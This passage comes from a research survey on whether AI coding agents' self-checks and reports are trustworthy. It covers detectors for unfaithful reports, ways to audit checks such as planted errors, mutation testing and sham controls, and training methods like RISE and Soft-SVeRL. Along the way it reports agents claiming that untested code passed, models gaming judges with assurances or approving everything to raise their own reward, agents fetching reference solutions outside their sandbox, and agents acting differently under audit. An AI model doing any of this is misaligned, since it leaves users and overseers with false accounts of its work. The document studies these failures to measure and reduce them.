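Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the actions before it. The detector has no access to the user's later complaints. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

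| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged claims that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 4.2% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector flagged unfaithful claims about 39 times as often as faithful ones, so it is clearly a real check by the standard used for the others. But it wrongly flagged the claim about the installed file because the agent had not checked whether the file was there. The real hit rate may also be lower than 87%, because the researchers' labels may contain some of the detector's mistakes.

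### Reports of success and reports of failure

*AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, applies a stricter standard, counting a final report as unsupported only if the agent's actions, files or earlier feedback contradict it. Six of 42 final reports on building a new agent were unsupported, as were three of 19 on improving an existing one.

The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In this small sample, admissions of failure were therefore more reliable than claims of success.

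In four of the six contradicted reports on new agents, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another report, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations working. In the feedback one round earlier, both example cases had scored 5 points out of 100, with no matching citations.

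An agent can also accurately describe work it did that isn't in the delivered version. In the improvement tasks, the benchmark automatically delivers the version with the best score on the visible cases. GPT-5.5 described features from its fourth version, but the benchmark delivered the third, which lacked them. The description would have misled a user who relied on it.

### A reminder that only postponed the claims

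*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines claims of verification when something prevents the agent from finishing. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, adds obstacles to software repairs, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change. At the end, the agent marks its work as verified or not verified, and it may give a reason for leaving it unverified.

In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 102 tasks with each of five obstacles, for 510 runs. The researchers counted a claim of "verified" as supported only if the agent had run a relevant check on the delivered code after its last change. Passing the benchmark's hidden tests was not enough, because a patch can be correct even if the agent never checked it.

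They then repeated the 510 runs with a program that checked for signs of an obstacle. When it found them, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and gave it a template for requesting help. In both sets of runs, when the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued with its remaining steps.

| | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
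| Unsupported claims before any help | 13 of 510 | 5 of 510 |
| Runs that continued after help | 83 | 217 |
| Unsupported claims over complete runs | 22 of 510 | 32 of 510 |

The reminder appeared to reduce unsupported claims at first (p = 0.035). Over complete runs, there were more unsupported claims with the reminder than without it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.156). Chen and colleagues conclude that the data do not establish a reduction for the complete system.

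They do not explain the reversal, but their counts suggest a reason. An agent that asked for help did not mark its work as verified at that point, so the additional unsupported claims must come from the runs that continued. There were nine such claims in the 83 continued runs without reminders (11%) and 27 in the 217 with them (12%). The rates were similar, but the reminder gave the agent many more opportunities to make unsupported claims. Part of the early drop probably occurred because more runs had stopped to ask for help instead of claiming to be finished.

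Agents also make unsupported claims when they face no obstacles. On 149 tasks without obstacles, the reviewer confirmed such claims in 14 runs of the ordinary program and 13 runs of the one with reminders, about 9% in each case. A single AI assistant judged all these claims and could see the overall results, so the exact counts are uncertain.

In the main ImpasseBench experiment, with eight models, agents marked their work as verified 5,674 times in the runs that the researchers considered for review. The review supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. Because so many were unresolved, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

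### What developers report about their own models

According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the two models were evaluated in the same way, this is a large improvement. But a code summary can be dishonest without mentioning a test, so the figure is not a rate of false verification claims. It also can't be compared with the 37.2% from real conversations, which came from different agents, tasks and criteria.

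The same card also describes failures in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) lists six recurring patterns from 886 internal sessions, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. These patterns show that a very capable model can still fail to check its work, but not how often it then claims that it did.

### Why training may leave false claims uncorrected

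Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch without testing it. One reports that it ran no tests, and the other reports that all tests passed. If the score depends only on the patch, both get the same score, so outcome-based selection neither rewards nor punishes the false claim on average, just as it gives no net credit to a check that doesn't affect the result. If the model already tends to end its reports with assurances of success, perhaps because it learned from developers who had run their tests, this training does not directly reduce that tendency.

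A grader who reads the report could worsen the problem by giving a higher score to work that sounds finished. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But in another experiment they cite, the judge preferred fixed persuasive answers with no information about the task in less than 1% of comparisons.

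These examples show that models can learn in training to exploit a judge who reads assurances, but not that coding agents came to make false claims this way. None of the studies of agents' reports compared agents trained with and without a score for accurate reporting, so the role of outcome-based selection is an inference from how the scores work.

Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the work. To test such a score, they would pair the same work with three reports: one accurate, one that overstates the result and one that is too cautious. The work should score the same in all three cases, and the accurate report should score higher than the other two. The cautious report matters because an agent could avoid false claims by leaving out what it had achieved, and the score should not reward that.

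FaithDetector's error rates suggest that this could work. Suppose a claim of verification earns one point if the detector accepts it and loses one if the detector flags it, while a report without such a claim earns nothing. A true claim would earn 0.96 points on average, and a false one would lose 0.74. But these error rates come from agents that had not trained against the detector. Such training would favor false claims that the detector misses, so it could catch a smaller share of them while the reports appeared to become more honest. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk and have not yet tested whether feedback from the detector makes agents' reports more accurate.

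## How can you measure whether a check works?

An agent can truthfully report that it ran a check even if the check could never have caught an error. To measure whether a check works, someone has to give it errors to catch, then remove it and see how the work turns out. The following procedure works for a model that rereads its answers, a coding agent that tests its patches, or a separate reviewer.

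1. List the errors the check should catch, and choose a way to judge the final work that does not depend on the check.
2. Run the check on work with planted errors and on clean work, without revealing which is which.
3. Record whether each flag leads to a repair, and whether the repair is right.
4. Remove the check from a random selection of tasks and compare the results.
5. Replace the check with a sham, a step of the same length that contains no checking, and compare again.
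6. Repeat the detection test on errors that the agent made itself.

Steps 2 and 3 need only a few hundred items, while steps 4 and 5 can take thousands of tasks. If a check flags correct work as often as incorrect work in step 2, it isn't detecting those errors, and a larger trial can only show whether it helps in some other way.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Suppose a coding agent reviews each of its patches before submitting it. Measuring whether this review works requires a list of the specific kinds of mistakes it should catch. The list might include wrong results on ordinary inputs, crashes on missing data, and damage to existing features.

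The auditor, meaning whoever measures the check, also needs a way to judge patches that doesn't rely on the review. The auditor could use known right answers, or tests that other people wrote and the agent cannot see. The agent's own tests would not work, because an error that got past them would count as a success. If the answers are free text, the auditor should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Otherwise, a review that only tidies the format can look like it corrected a wrong answer.

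### Planting the errors

The auditor takes 400 correct patches, picks 200 at random and puts one error in each. The agent then reviews all 400 under the same instructions. (For a check inside a chain of reasoning, the auditor can alter the steps before it, as the True-Thinking Score does.)

Suppose the review flags 60 of the 200 patches with planted errors and 20 of the 200 clean ones. Its hit rate is 30% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common errors are in real work. If 10% of the agent's patches are wrong, 1,000 of them divide like this:

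| | Wrong patches | Right patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Passed | 70 | 810 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A flag is right in 30 of 120 cases, or 25%. Of the 880 patches that pass, 70 are wrong, so a pass lowers the chance of error only from 10% to about 8%. In general, if p is the share of work that is wrong, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate,

chance that a flag is right = p·h / [p·h + (1 − p)·a]

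chance that passed work is wrong = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

This review detects errors, since it flags wrong patches three times as often as right ones. But a user who reads "reviewed, no problems found" has little more reason to trust the patch than before.

The two rates are also uncertain. The standard error of a share s measured on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Here the interval is 24% to 36% for the hit rate and 6% to 14% for the false-alarm rate. A flag would be right 16% of the time at the worst ends of both intervals and 40% of the time at the best ends.

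These intervals assume independent items, so each patch gets only one error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage were about three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. Similarly, putting twenty errors in each of ten documents would provide less information than putting one error in each of 200 documents.

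The auditor should also note which error each flag identifies. The review flags 10% of clean patches, and it probably flags patches whose planted error it missed at the same rate. If so, it found only about 22% of the planted errors, and its other flags on faulty patches were accidental. An accidental flag can still warn a user, but it is unlikely to lead the agent to the right repair.

### Following each flag to a repair

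Suppose the review flags 60 planted errors and 20 clean patches, and the agent then repairs 18 of those errors and breaks two of those clean patches. It has corrected 9% of the 200 wrong patches and broken 1% of the 200 correct ones.

The review's effect on accuracy depends on the share of first drafts that are wrong, as in the formula for the gain from revision. If 10% of 1,000 patches are wrong, the review corrects nine and spoils nine, so accuracy stays at 90%. If 30% are wrong, it corrects 27 and spoils seven, which raises accuracy from 70% to 72%.

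Tracking what happens after each flag also helps to find the weak point. Better repair would help even if the review detected no more errors. In the 10% case, if the agent repaired every error that the review flagged, the review would correct 30 patches instead of nine, for a gain of 2.1 points.

### Removing the check at random

The 2-point gain is predicted from planted errors, so it still needs to be tested on real tasks. In that test, experimenters should choose at random which tasks the agent reviews, so that difficulty cannot influence the choice.

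Agents do not always follow instructions to add or drop a check. When Chen, Peng and colleagues asked models to start or stop writing test files, the models changed their behavior as asked on 37–93% of tasks. The auditor should still compare all tasks by the instruction given, whether or not the agent followed it, because the tasks on which an agent complies are not a random selection. But partial compliance makes the measured effect smaller. If a check adds 2 points on the tasks where the agent complies, and those make up 37% of the total, the overall gain is only 0.7 points, and detecting it takes about seven times as many tasks as detecting a 2-point gain.

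Running the no-check condition twice shows how much results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. The earlier method it adapts also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. If the check is a review, a positive control could be a reviewer that has the right answer. If a trial can't detect the benefit of that reviewer, it won't detect the benefit of a weaker one.

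### Why small trials mislead

Suppose the agent solves 70% of its tasks without the review and 72% with it. If the auditor uses separate tasks for the two conditions, each condition needs

tasks per condition = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2s(1 − s) / δ²

where s is the success rate without the review and δ is the change to detect. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when the review has no effect. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the trial detects a real change of this size four times out of five. The calculation is 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0004, or about 8,200 tasks per condition. It assumes that the tasks are independent and that results vary equally in both conditions.

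Running every task both with and without the review is more efficient, because it removes most of the variation in difficulty. Only tasks whose outcome flips between the two runs then say anything about the difference. If d is the share of tasks that flip,

number of paired tasks = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to results that are either right or wrong. The difference between a task's two results is +1, −1 or 0, and its variance is d − δ², where d is the share of tasks whose result flips and δ is the average difference. If 7% of tasks flip from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, d is 12%, δ is 2 percentage points, and the trial needs about 2,350 tasks, each run twice.

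Assuming that 12% of outcomes flip is reasonable but not cautious. In the four comparisons by Chen, Peng and colleagues, between 39 and 105 of 500 outcomes flipped, or 8–21%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to s(1 − s), where s is the success rate. For a success rate of 70%, this is 21%. If 21% of outcomes flip, the required number of tasks rises to about 4,100.

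A trial with 100 paired tasks would on average gain seven successes and lose five. In nearly a quarter of such trials, the losses would outnumber the gains by chance, making a helpful review seem harmful. A trial with 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would detect the 2-point gain only about 25% of the time. The measured gain would have to exceed about 3 points to be statistically significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true one by at least half.

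McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired outcomes. It compares the number of flips in each direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the standard or "mid-p" version because the exact conditional version has considerably less power. The free program G*Power calculates the sample size the test needs, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains which values to enter.

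Running each task several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to 2–4. But averaging mainly reduces the number of tasks needed, not the number of runs, so it is worthwhile when suitable tasks are scarce. If chance variation between runs accounts for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.12 in the example, running each task five times per condition would reduce the requirement from 2,350 tasks to about 780 but increase the number of runs from 4,700 to 7,800.

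A result that is not significant doesn't show that a check has no effect. To show that it has none worth counting, the auditor should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as anything under 1 point, and then see whether the whole 95% interval lies within that range. For GPT-5.2 in the test-writing experiment, the interval was too wide to show this.

### Comparing the check with a sham

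If the review raises success by 2 points, the gain may come from catching errors or from giving the model more computation and another chance to answer. Comparing the review with a sham task separates these explanations. For the sham, the agent could write a description of its patch for the user's manual, about as long as the review, and then submit a final version. It would have the same opportunity to change the patch but no instruction to look for errors.

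Suppose the success rate is 70.0% with no extra step, 71.5% with the sham and 72.0% with the review. Then 1.5 of the review's 2 points come from something other than checking. Confirming the remaining half-point would take about 37,700 paired tasks if 12% of outcomes still flip between the sham and the review, because halving a difference quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. Most auditors will have to settle for an interval that shows how large the review's own contribution could be.

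It is hard to write a sham check that has no side effects. If the sham is a description of the patch, the agent may notice an error while writing it, and the comparison would then understate the value of checking. Irrelevant text may instead distract the agent and lower its success, which would make checking look more valuable than it is. Using both kinds of sham gives some idea of the range.

A sham review can also flag patches at random. When 30% of patches are wrong, the real review in the example flags 16% of all patches. An auditor could instead flag a random 16%, so that the agent revises just as many. If the agent still repaired 30% of the wrong patches flagged and broke 10% of the right ones, 1,000 tasks would yield about 14 repairs and 11 new errors. The gain would be 0.3 percentage points instead of 2.0, and the other 1.7 points would come from the real review's ability to tell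 wrong patches from right ones. In practice, repairs may be rarer with random flags, because the agent can also learn from a real flag what is wrong.

The auditor can let a coding agent write and run tests but hide the results. Any benefit that remains comes from writing the tests rather than seeing them fail, perhaps because writing them makes the agent think about the inputs.

### Repeating the test on natural errors

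A check that catches most planted errors may not catch most of the errors an agent makes itself. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had left in their own answers, even when those errors appeared in a user's message.

To collect natural errors, the auditor saves each draft just before the check, judges it with the independent measure, and records whether the check flagged it. Using only the errors that remain in finished work would make the hit rate too low, because it would leave out the errors that the check caught and the agent fixed.

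Suppose 100 of 1,000 saved patches are wrong, and the review flags 12 of them along with 90 of the 900 right ones. The hit rate is then 12% instead of 30%. About 12% of flagged patches are wrong, as are 9.8% of those that pass, compared with 10% of all patches. So although the review detected some planted errors, it barely distinguishes wrong patches from right ones in the agent's real work.

### Mutation testing

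For software tests, programmers have a well-established way to plant errors. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the code and changes one small thing in each, such as replacing "equal to" with "not equal to". Each altered copy is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the usual measure:

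mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out equivalent mutants, whose changes alter nothing that the program does. Suppose a car-rental company charges a daily rate but never less than a minimum:

```python
def charge(days, rate, minimum):
    total = days * rate
    if total < minimum:
        total = minimum
    return total
```

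The table shows how two tests respond to three mutants.

| Change to the code | Test that `charge(2, 2, 1)` is 4 | Test that `charge(3, 20, 50)` is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| `days * rate` becomes `days + rate` | Passes, since 2 + 2 is also 4 | Fails |
| `<` becomes `>` | Fails | Fails |
| `<` becomes `<=` | Passes | Passes |

The last mutant is equivalent. It differs from the original code only when the total equals the minimum, and then it replaces a number with the same number. Leaving it out gives scores of 50% and 100%. Including it would lower them to 33% and 67%, and no test could reach 100%. Since no program can recognize every equivalent mutant, people often have to sort the survivors by hand.

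Even a score of 100% means only that a test killed these particular mutants. Neither test covers a rental below the minimum, so both would miss a mutant that left out the minimum.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) used mutation testing to compare tests written by three coding agents with tests written by people. The table gives the average results. Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run.

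| Author | Tests written | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 503 | 90.5% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 210 | 87.5% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 58 | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| Human | 752 | 73.0% | 56.6% |

Codex came close to the human score with less than a tenth as many tests, so the number of tests is a poor guide to how many errors they catch. Coverage can also be a poor guide, because a test can run a line without checking its result. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports sets of tests that ran every line but killed only 4% of the mutants. Conversely, in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), of the generated tests that caught faults missed by all existing tests, about half added no coverage.

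Surviving mutants, the faulty programs that a test fails to catch, can show why the test is weak. One such program in *TestSuiteBench* produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Egashira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's test had requested the right shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) found a less visible weakness in tests of an air traffic control simulator. In a holding pattern, an aircraft repeatedly flies an oval over a fixed point. One mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the oval 24% narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published procedures instead, the tests caught eight more of the 46 mutants.

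Mutation scores are useful only if tests that kill more mutants also find more real bugs. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, the ones whose tests killed more mutants also detected more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.86). The correlation was weak among sets of tests by the same model. The mutation score is therefore better for comparing models than for comparing sets of tests from one model.

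Mutation testing also cannot measure whether tests expose a bug that is already in the code, because it starts with tests that pass on the unaltered program. If that program is wrong, this requirement removes the tests that reveal the error.

### How an audit can go wrong

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. Charoosaei and colleagues warn that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logical mistakes and too few faults in the design of an algorithm. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. Egashira and colleagues show a mutant, a program with a planted error, that failed only when a user entered the three website names used in an existing test, so even a thorough tester would probably have missed the error. They prevented such cases by telling the model that made the mutants to change the program's logic instead.

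The way an auditor selects errors can also determine the result. Kiele, Saad and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, show a language model the existing tests and ask for faults that those tests miss. This is a good way to find gaps, but the tests' catch rate on faults that fit the request is zero by design. An auditor who plants errors by hand may instead get a catch rate that is too high. Canedo points out that if a test's author also picks the mutations, the mutations inherit the author's blind spots.

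One safeguard is to compare how hard planted and natural errors are to detect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines a fault's difficulty as the share of tests that do not trigger it. A fault that 80 of 100 tests trigger has a difficulty of 0.2, and one that only two trigger has 0.98. If most planted errors are near 0.2 and most natural ones near 0.98, the planted errors will make the check look too good. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) also measures how closely planted errors, called mutants, resemble real bugs, for example by whether the tests that reveal a real bug detect the mutant too.

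A judge that makes the same mistakes as the check can also inflate the check's measured hit rate. In the 1,000-patch example, the review flags 30 of 100 wrong patches. Suppose the auditor uses a language model as the judge, and it overlooks 40 of the 70 wrong patches that the review missed. The auditor then counts only 60 wrong patches, so the hit rate appears to be 50% instead of 30%, and the share of passed patches that are wrong appears to be 3.4% instead of 8%.

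A judge from another company is not necessarily independent. In *TestSuiteBench*, 41% of the 12,130 mutants survived the tests of all three models that Egashira and colleagues compared. Given the models' scores, only about 18% would have survived if their misses had been unrelated. Some mutants are hard for every tester to catch, and some errors are likely to be hard for every judge to catch.

Judges that agree may all be making the same mistake. In Tsui's comparison of three models as judges, all three agreed on 95% of 238 answers, but the judges had been given the right answers. Hamdi and colleagues asked three models to classify what was wrong with agents' checks, a less clear-cut task, and all three agreed in only 104 of 249 cases. A knowledgeable person should examine a random sample of the judge's decisions, including work that both the judge and the check accepted.

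An agent may also recognize the audit and check more carefully than usual. Crude errors can reveal the audit, as can a session in which half the items are wrong. Planted errors are less conspicuous when mixed into ordinary work at the natural rate, but at a 10% error rate, 200 planted errors require 1,800 clean items. The auditor can also compare how long the agent's reviews are and how many commands it runs with its everyday use. A large difference suggests that the audit has changed the agent's behavior.

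Agents may also find the answers. In preliminary runs by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents searched for the reference solutions outside their workspace. The researchers then isolated the agents from those files, but some that still had internet access downloaded material from the benchmark's public site, which contained tasks from an earlier version.

Finally, an average hit rate doesn't show whether a check catches the errors that matter most. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. A check that catches 30% of the ordinary errors but never the expensive one prevents less than 3% of the total loss. A randomized trial is unlikely to reveal this. If the expensive error occurs once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 79% chance that it won't occur among 2,350 tasks.

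Auditors should plant a separate set of serious errors and report the check's hit rate on that set by itself. Catching every error in a small set is weak evidence that a check works. If a check catches 30 out of 30, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses.

### What each result shows

| Audit result | What it shows | What it does not show |
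|---|---|---|
| The check flags many planted errors, but nobody ran it on clean work | It can raise a flag when these errors are present | That it distinguishes wrong work from right work |
| It flags planted errors much more often than clean work | It detects errors of this kind | That it detects the agent's own errors, or that flags lead to repairs |
| It flags errors, but few repairs follow | The agent makes little use of the flags | That the flags would be useless to a person |
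| Randomly assigned tasks succeed more often with the check | The step improves results | That it does so by catching errors |
| The check does better than a sham of equal length | Its benefit goes beyond extra text and another chance to answer | Which errors it catches |
| A small trial finds no significant difference | Effects outside the 95% interval are unlikely | That the check has no effect |
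| The tests have a high mutation score | They catch many small faults added to working code | That they would expose an error already in the code |
| The hit rate on natural errors is close to the false-alarm rate | A pass says almost nothing about this agent's work | That the check is useless for another agent or another kind of error |
| The hit rate on natural errors is well above the false-alarm rate | The check detects errors that the agent really makes | That it catches rare and costly ones |

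## What makes a check catch more errors?

If an audit shows that a check misses most errors, developers can train the model to judge work more accurately. Such training has made models much better at judging their own solutions to math problems, but has barely increased the number of problems they solve. Developers can also give the check information that the author of the work did not have, such as the result of a hidden test. This kind of information has helped coding agents that could not find their own mistakes.

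### Rewarding accurate verdicts

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for judging its own solutions as well as for solving problems. The model solves a batch of mathematics problems, and a program scores the answers against an answer key. The model then criticizes some of these solutions and predicts the score of each. It earns a reward for a correct prediction, so it does better by rejecting a wrong solution than by approving it.

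Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with RISE, and on problem solving alone for comparison. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Parameters | Problems solved, solving alone | Problems solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, solving alone | Correct verdicts, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
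| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

RISE raised the share of correct verdicts by 23 to 48 percentage points and the share of solved problems by about 1 point or less. The researchers measured checking directly by comparing each verdict with the answer key.

However, a model can get many verdicts right by giving the same verdict every time. The smallest model trained on solving alone got 24.0% of its answers right, so approving everything would have made about 24% of its verdicts correct, close to the actual 26.8%. The smallest model trained with RISE got 24.4% of its answers right, so rejecting everything would have made about 76% of its verdicts correct, slightly more than the actual 74.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from rejecting more answers. The results on MATH500 are better evidence. The smallest RISE model solved 54.6% of those problems, so giving the same verdict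 every time would have made at most about 55% of its verdicts correct, compared with the actual 75.9%.

One problem was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on solving answered 222 and checked that it is divisible by 2 and 3, but not that it is divisible by 5, as a multiple of 30 must be. The RISE model answered 2220, then confirmed that its digits add up to a multiple of 3 and that it ends in 0, a test that 222 would have failed.

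Liu and colleagues used each model's verdicts to weight a vote among four of its solutions. Compared with an unweighted vote, this raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The model also needs to practice checking its current solutions. When the researchers instead used solutions collected in advance from a model trained only to solve problems, the model solved problems about as well, but its verdicts were much less accurate.

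### Checking an answer without solving the problem again

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *S2R* that existing models, when asked to verify an answer, tended to solve the problem again and compare the results. The researchers preferred what they call "confirmative" verification, which tests the answer without re-solving the problem.

Suppose a model has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and answers 6. It can check by solving the equation again, getting 5 and noticing the difference. It can also substitute 6 for x and see that the left side is 23, not 20. The model may repeat its mistake when it solves the equation again, but substitution takes different steps.

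Ma and colleagues built training examples from the model's own failed attempts. Each attempt is followed by a verdict that it is wrong, and the example ends with a correct solution. The model learned to imitate the verdicts and the final solution, but not the failed attempts.

They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. One scored only the last solution, and the other scored every solution and every verdict, with +1 for a verdict that matched the answer key and −1 for one that didn't. Scoring every step was particularly good at making the intermediate steps more accurate, while scoring only the last solution gave stronger models more freedom to explore.

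After training on about 3,100 examples meant to teach checking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 81.6% of the MATH500 problems, up from 51.0%. Training it instead on the same number of long reasoning examples from a stronger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, raised its score to 80.2%. These scores count only final answers, so any benefit from better checking has to be inferred. The small gap between them suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on this particular way of teaching checks.

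### Reading a verdict from one probability

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, replace the written verdict with a number. Once the model has finished a solution, a program looks up how likely the model is to write a particular unused token next. Training raises this probability after right solutions and keeps it low after wrong ones. For two of the three models they tested, the score is

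self-score = 0.1 × (natural logarithm of the token's probability + 23)

Before training, the logarithm of the token's probability is about −23 after any solution, which gives a score of 0. The training target after a right solution is −13, which gives a score of 1. The program approves any solution that scores above 0.5. Even at −13, the model would write the token only about twice in a million times, so this scoring method hardly affects what it writes.

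Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of these verdicts directly, using an F1 score that combines two shares:

F1 = 2 × (right solutions approved × wrong solutions rejected) / (right solutions approved + wrong solutions rejected)

The F1 score here combines the hit rate (the share of wrong solutions rejected) with one minus the false-alarm rate (the share of right solutions approved). The F1 in Song's comparison of review sessions combined different quantities. A model that approves everything gets an F1 of zero. An F1 of 80% can mean a hit rate of 80% with a false-alarm rate of 20%, or a hit rate of 69% with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

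On mathematics problems, the three models reached F1 scores of 72.5%, 79.6% and 77.6%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the same models reached 51.0%, 49.2% and 38.8%, but they gave written verdicts, so the two sets of models differ in the form of the verdict as well as in training. Problem solving improved by only 0.5 to 2.0 points.

During training on general reasoning questions, the F1 was only 65–70%. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the model was weaker in these subjects and the small language model that judged its answers was unreliable. A single number also doesn't show which step the model needs to repair.

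### Grading the reasons for a verdict

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to score written mathematical proofs. Experts had scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. The researchers found that the verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score while citing flaws that did not exist.

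The researchers trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier also supplied these ratings, so they are not independent of the training. The verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before, so its reviews gave better reasons without identifying more of the bad proofs.

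The model that wrote the proofs had a related weakness. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded its self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessed score × quality of the reasons

The model gets some reward for accurately describing a proof's flaws, but much more for fixing them. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model calls it perfect and 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof that the model correctly recognizes as perfect scores 1.

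The trained model could improve its proofs by assessing and rewriting them several times, although the researchers' own verifier scored them. Human experts gave its work on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates 118 out of 120 points, when the best human score was 90. For those problems, the system started with 64 candidate proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The result therefore reflects a lot of computation as well as any improvement in checking.

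### When a model's verdict sets its own reward

RISE checks each verdict against an answer key. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers may base the reward on the model's own verdicts. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft-SVeRL* how this can fail. They trained a model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and do not use the word *travel*". The same model judged whether each response met each requirement, and the reward was based on the share of requirements it approved.

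Let g be the share of requirements that the responses really meet, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate. The average share approved is then

g(1 − a) + (1 − g)(1 − h)

With g = 60%, h = 70% and a = 10%, the model approves 66% of its responses. If it learns to write better responses, so that g rises to 80%, it approves 78%. If it instead learns to approve everything, the share rises to 100% with no improvement in the responses.

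Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" and give two reasons. First, the writer and the judge are the same model, so the judge is likely to be overconfident about the kinds of responses the writer readily produces. Second, because they share parameters, a training update can improve the writing or make the judge more lenient, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. The small multiplication models also became more lenient, but their reward came from an answer key, so they could not raise it just by approving more answers.

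The remedy has three parts. The model judges each requirement several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also practices judging on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, using its votes as labels when they are clear enough. A penalty lowers the number of "yes" votes on responses that did not pass every requirement.

The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following that uses fixed rules to decide whether a response complies.

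| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Model's own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Own verdicts, known labels, three votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same plus recent responses | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with eight votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Fixed copy of the starting model as judge | 200 | 73.8% |
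| Separate 20-billion-parameter judge | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter judge | 200 | 84.0% |

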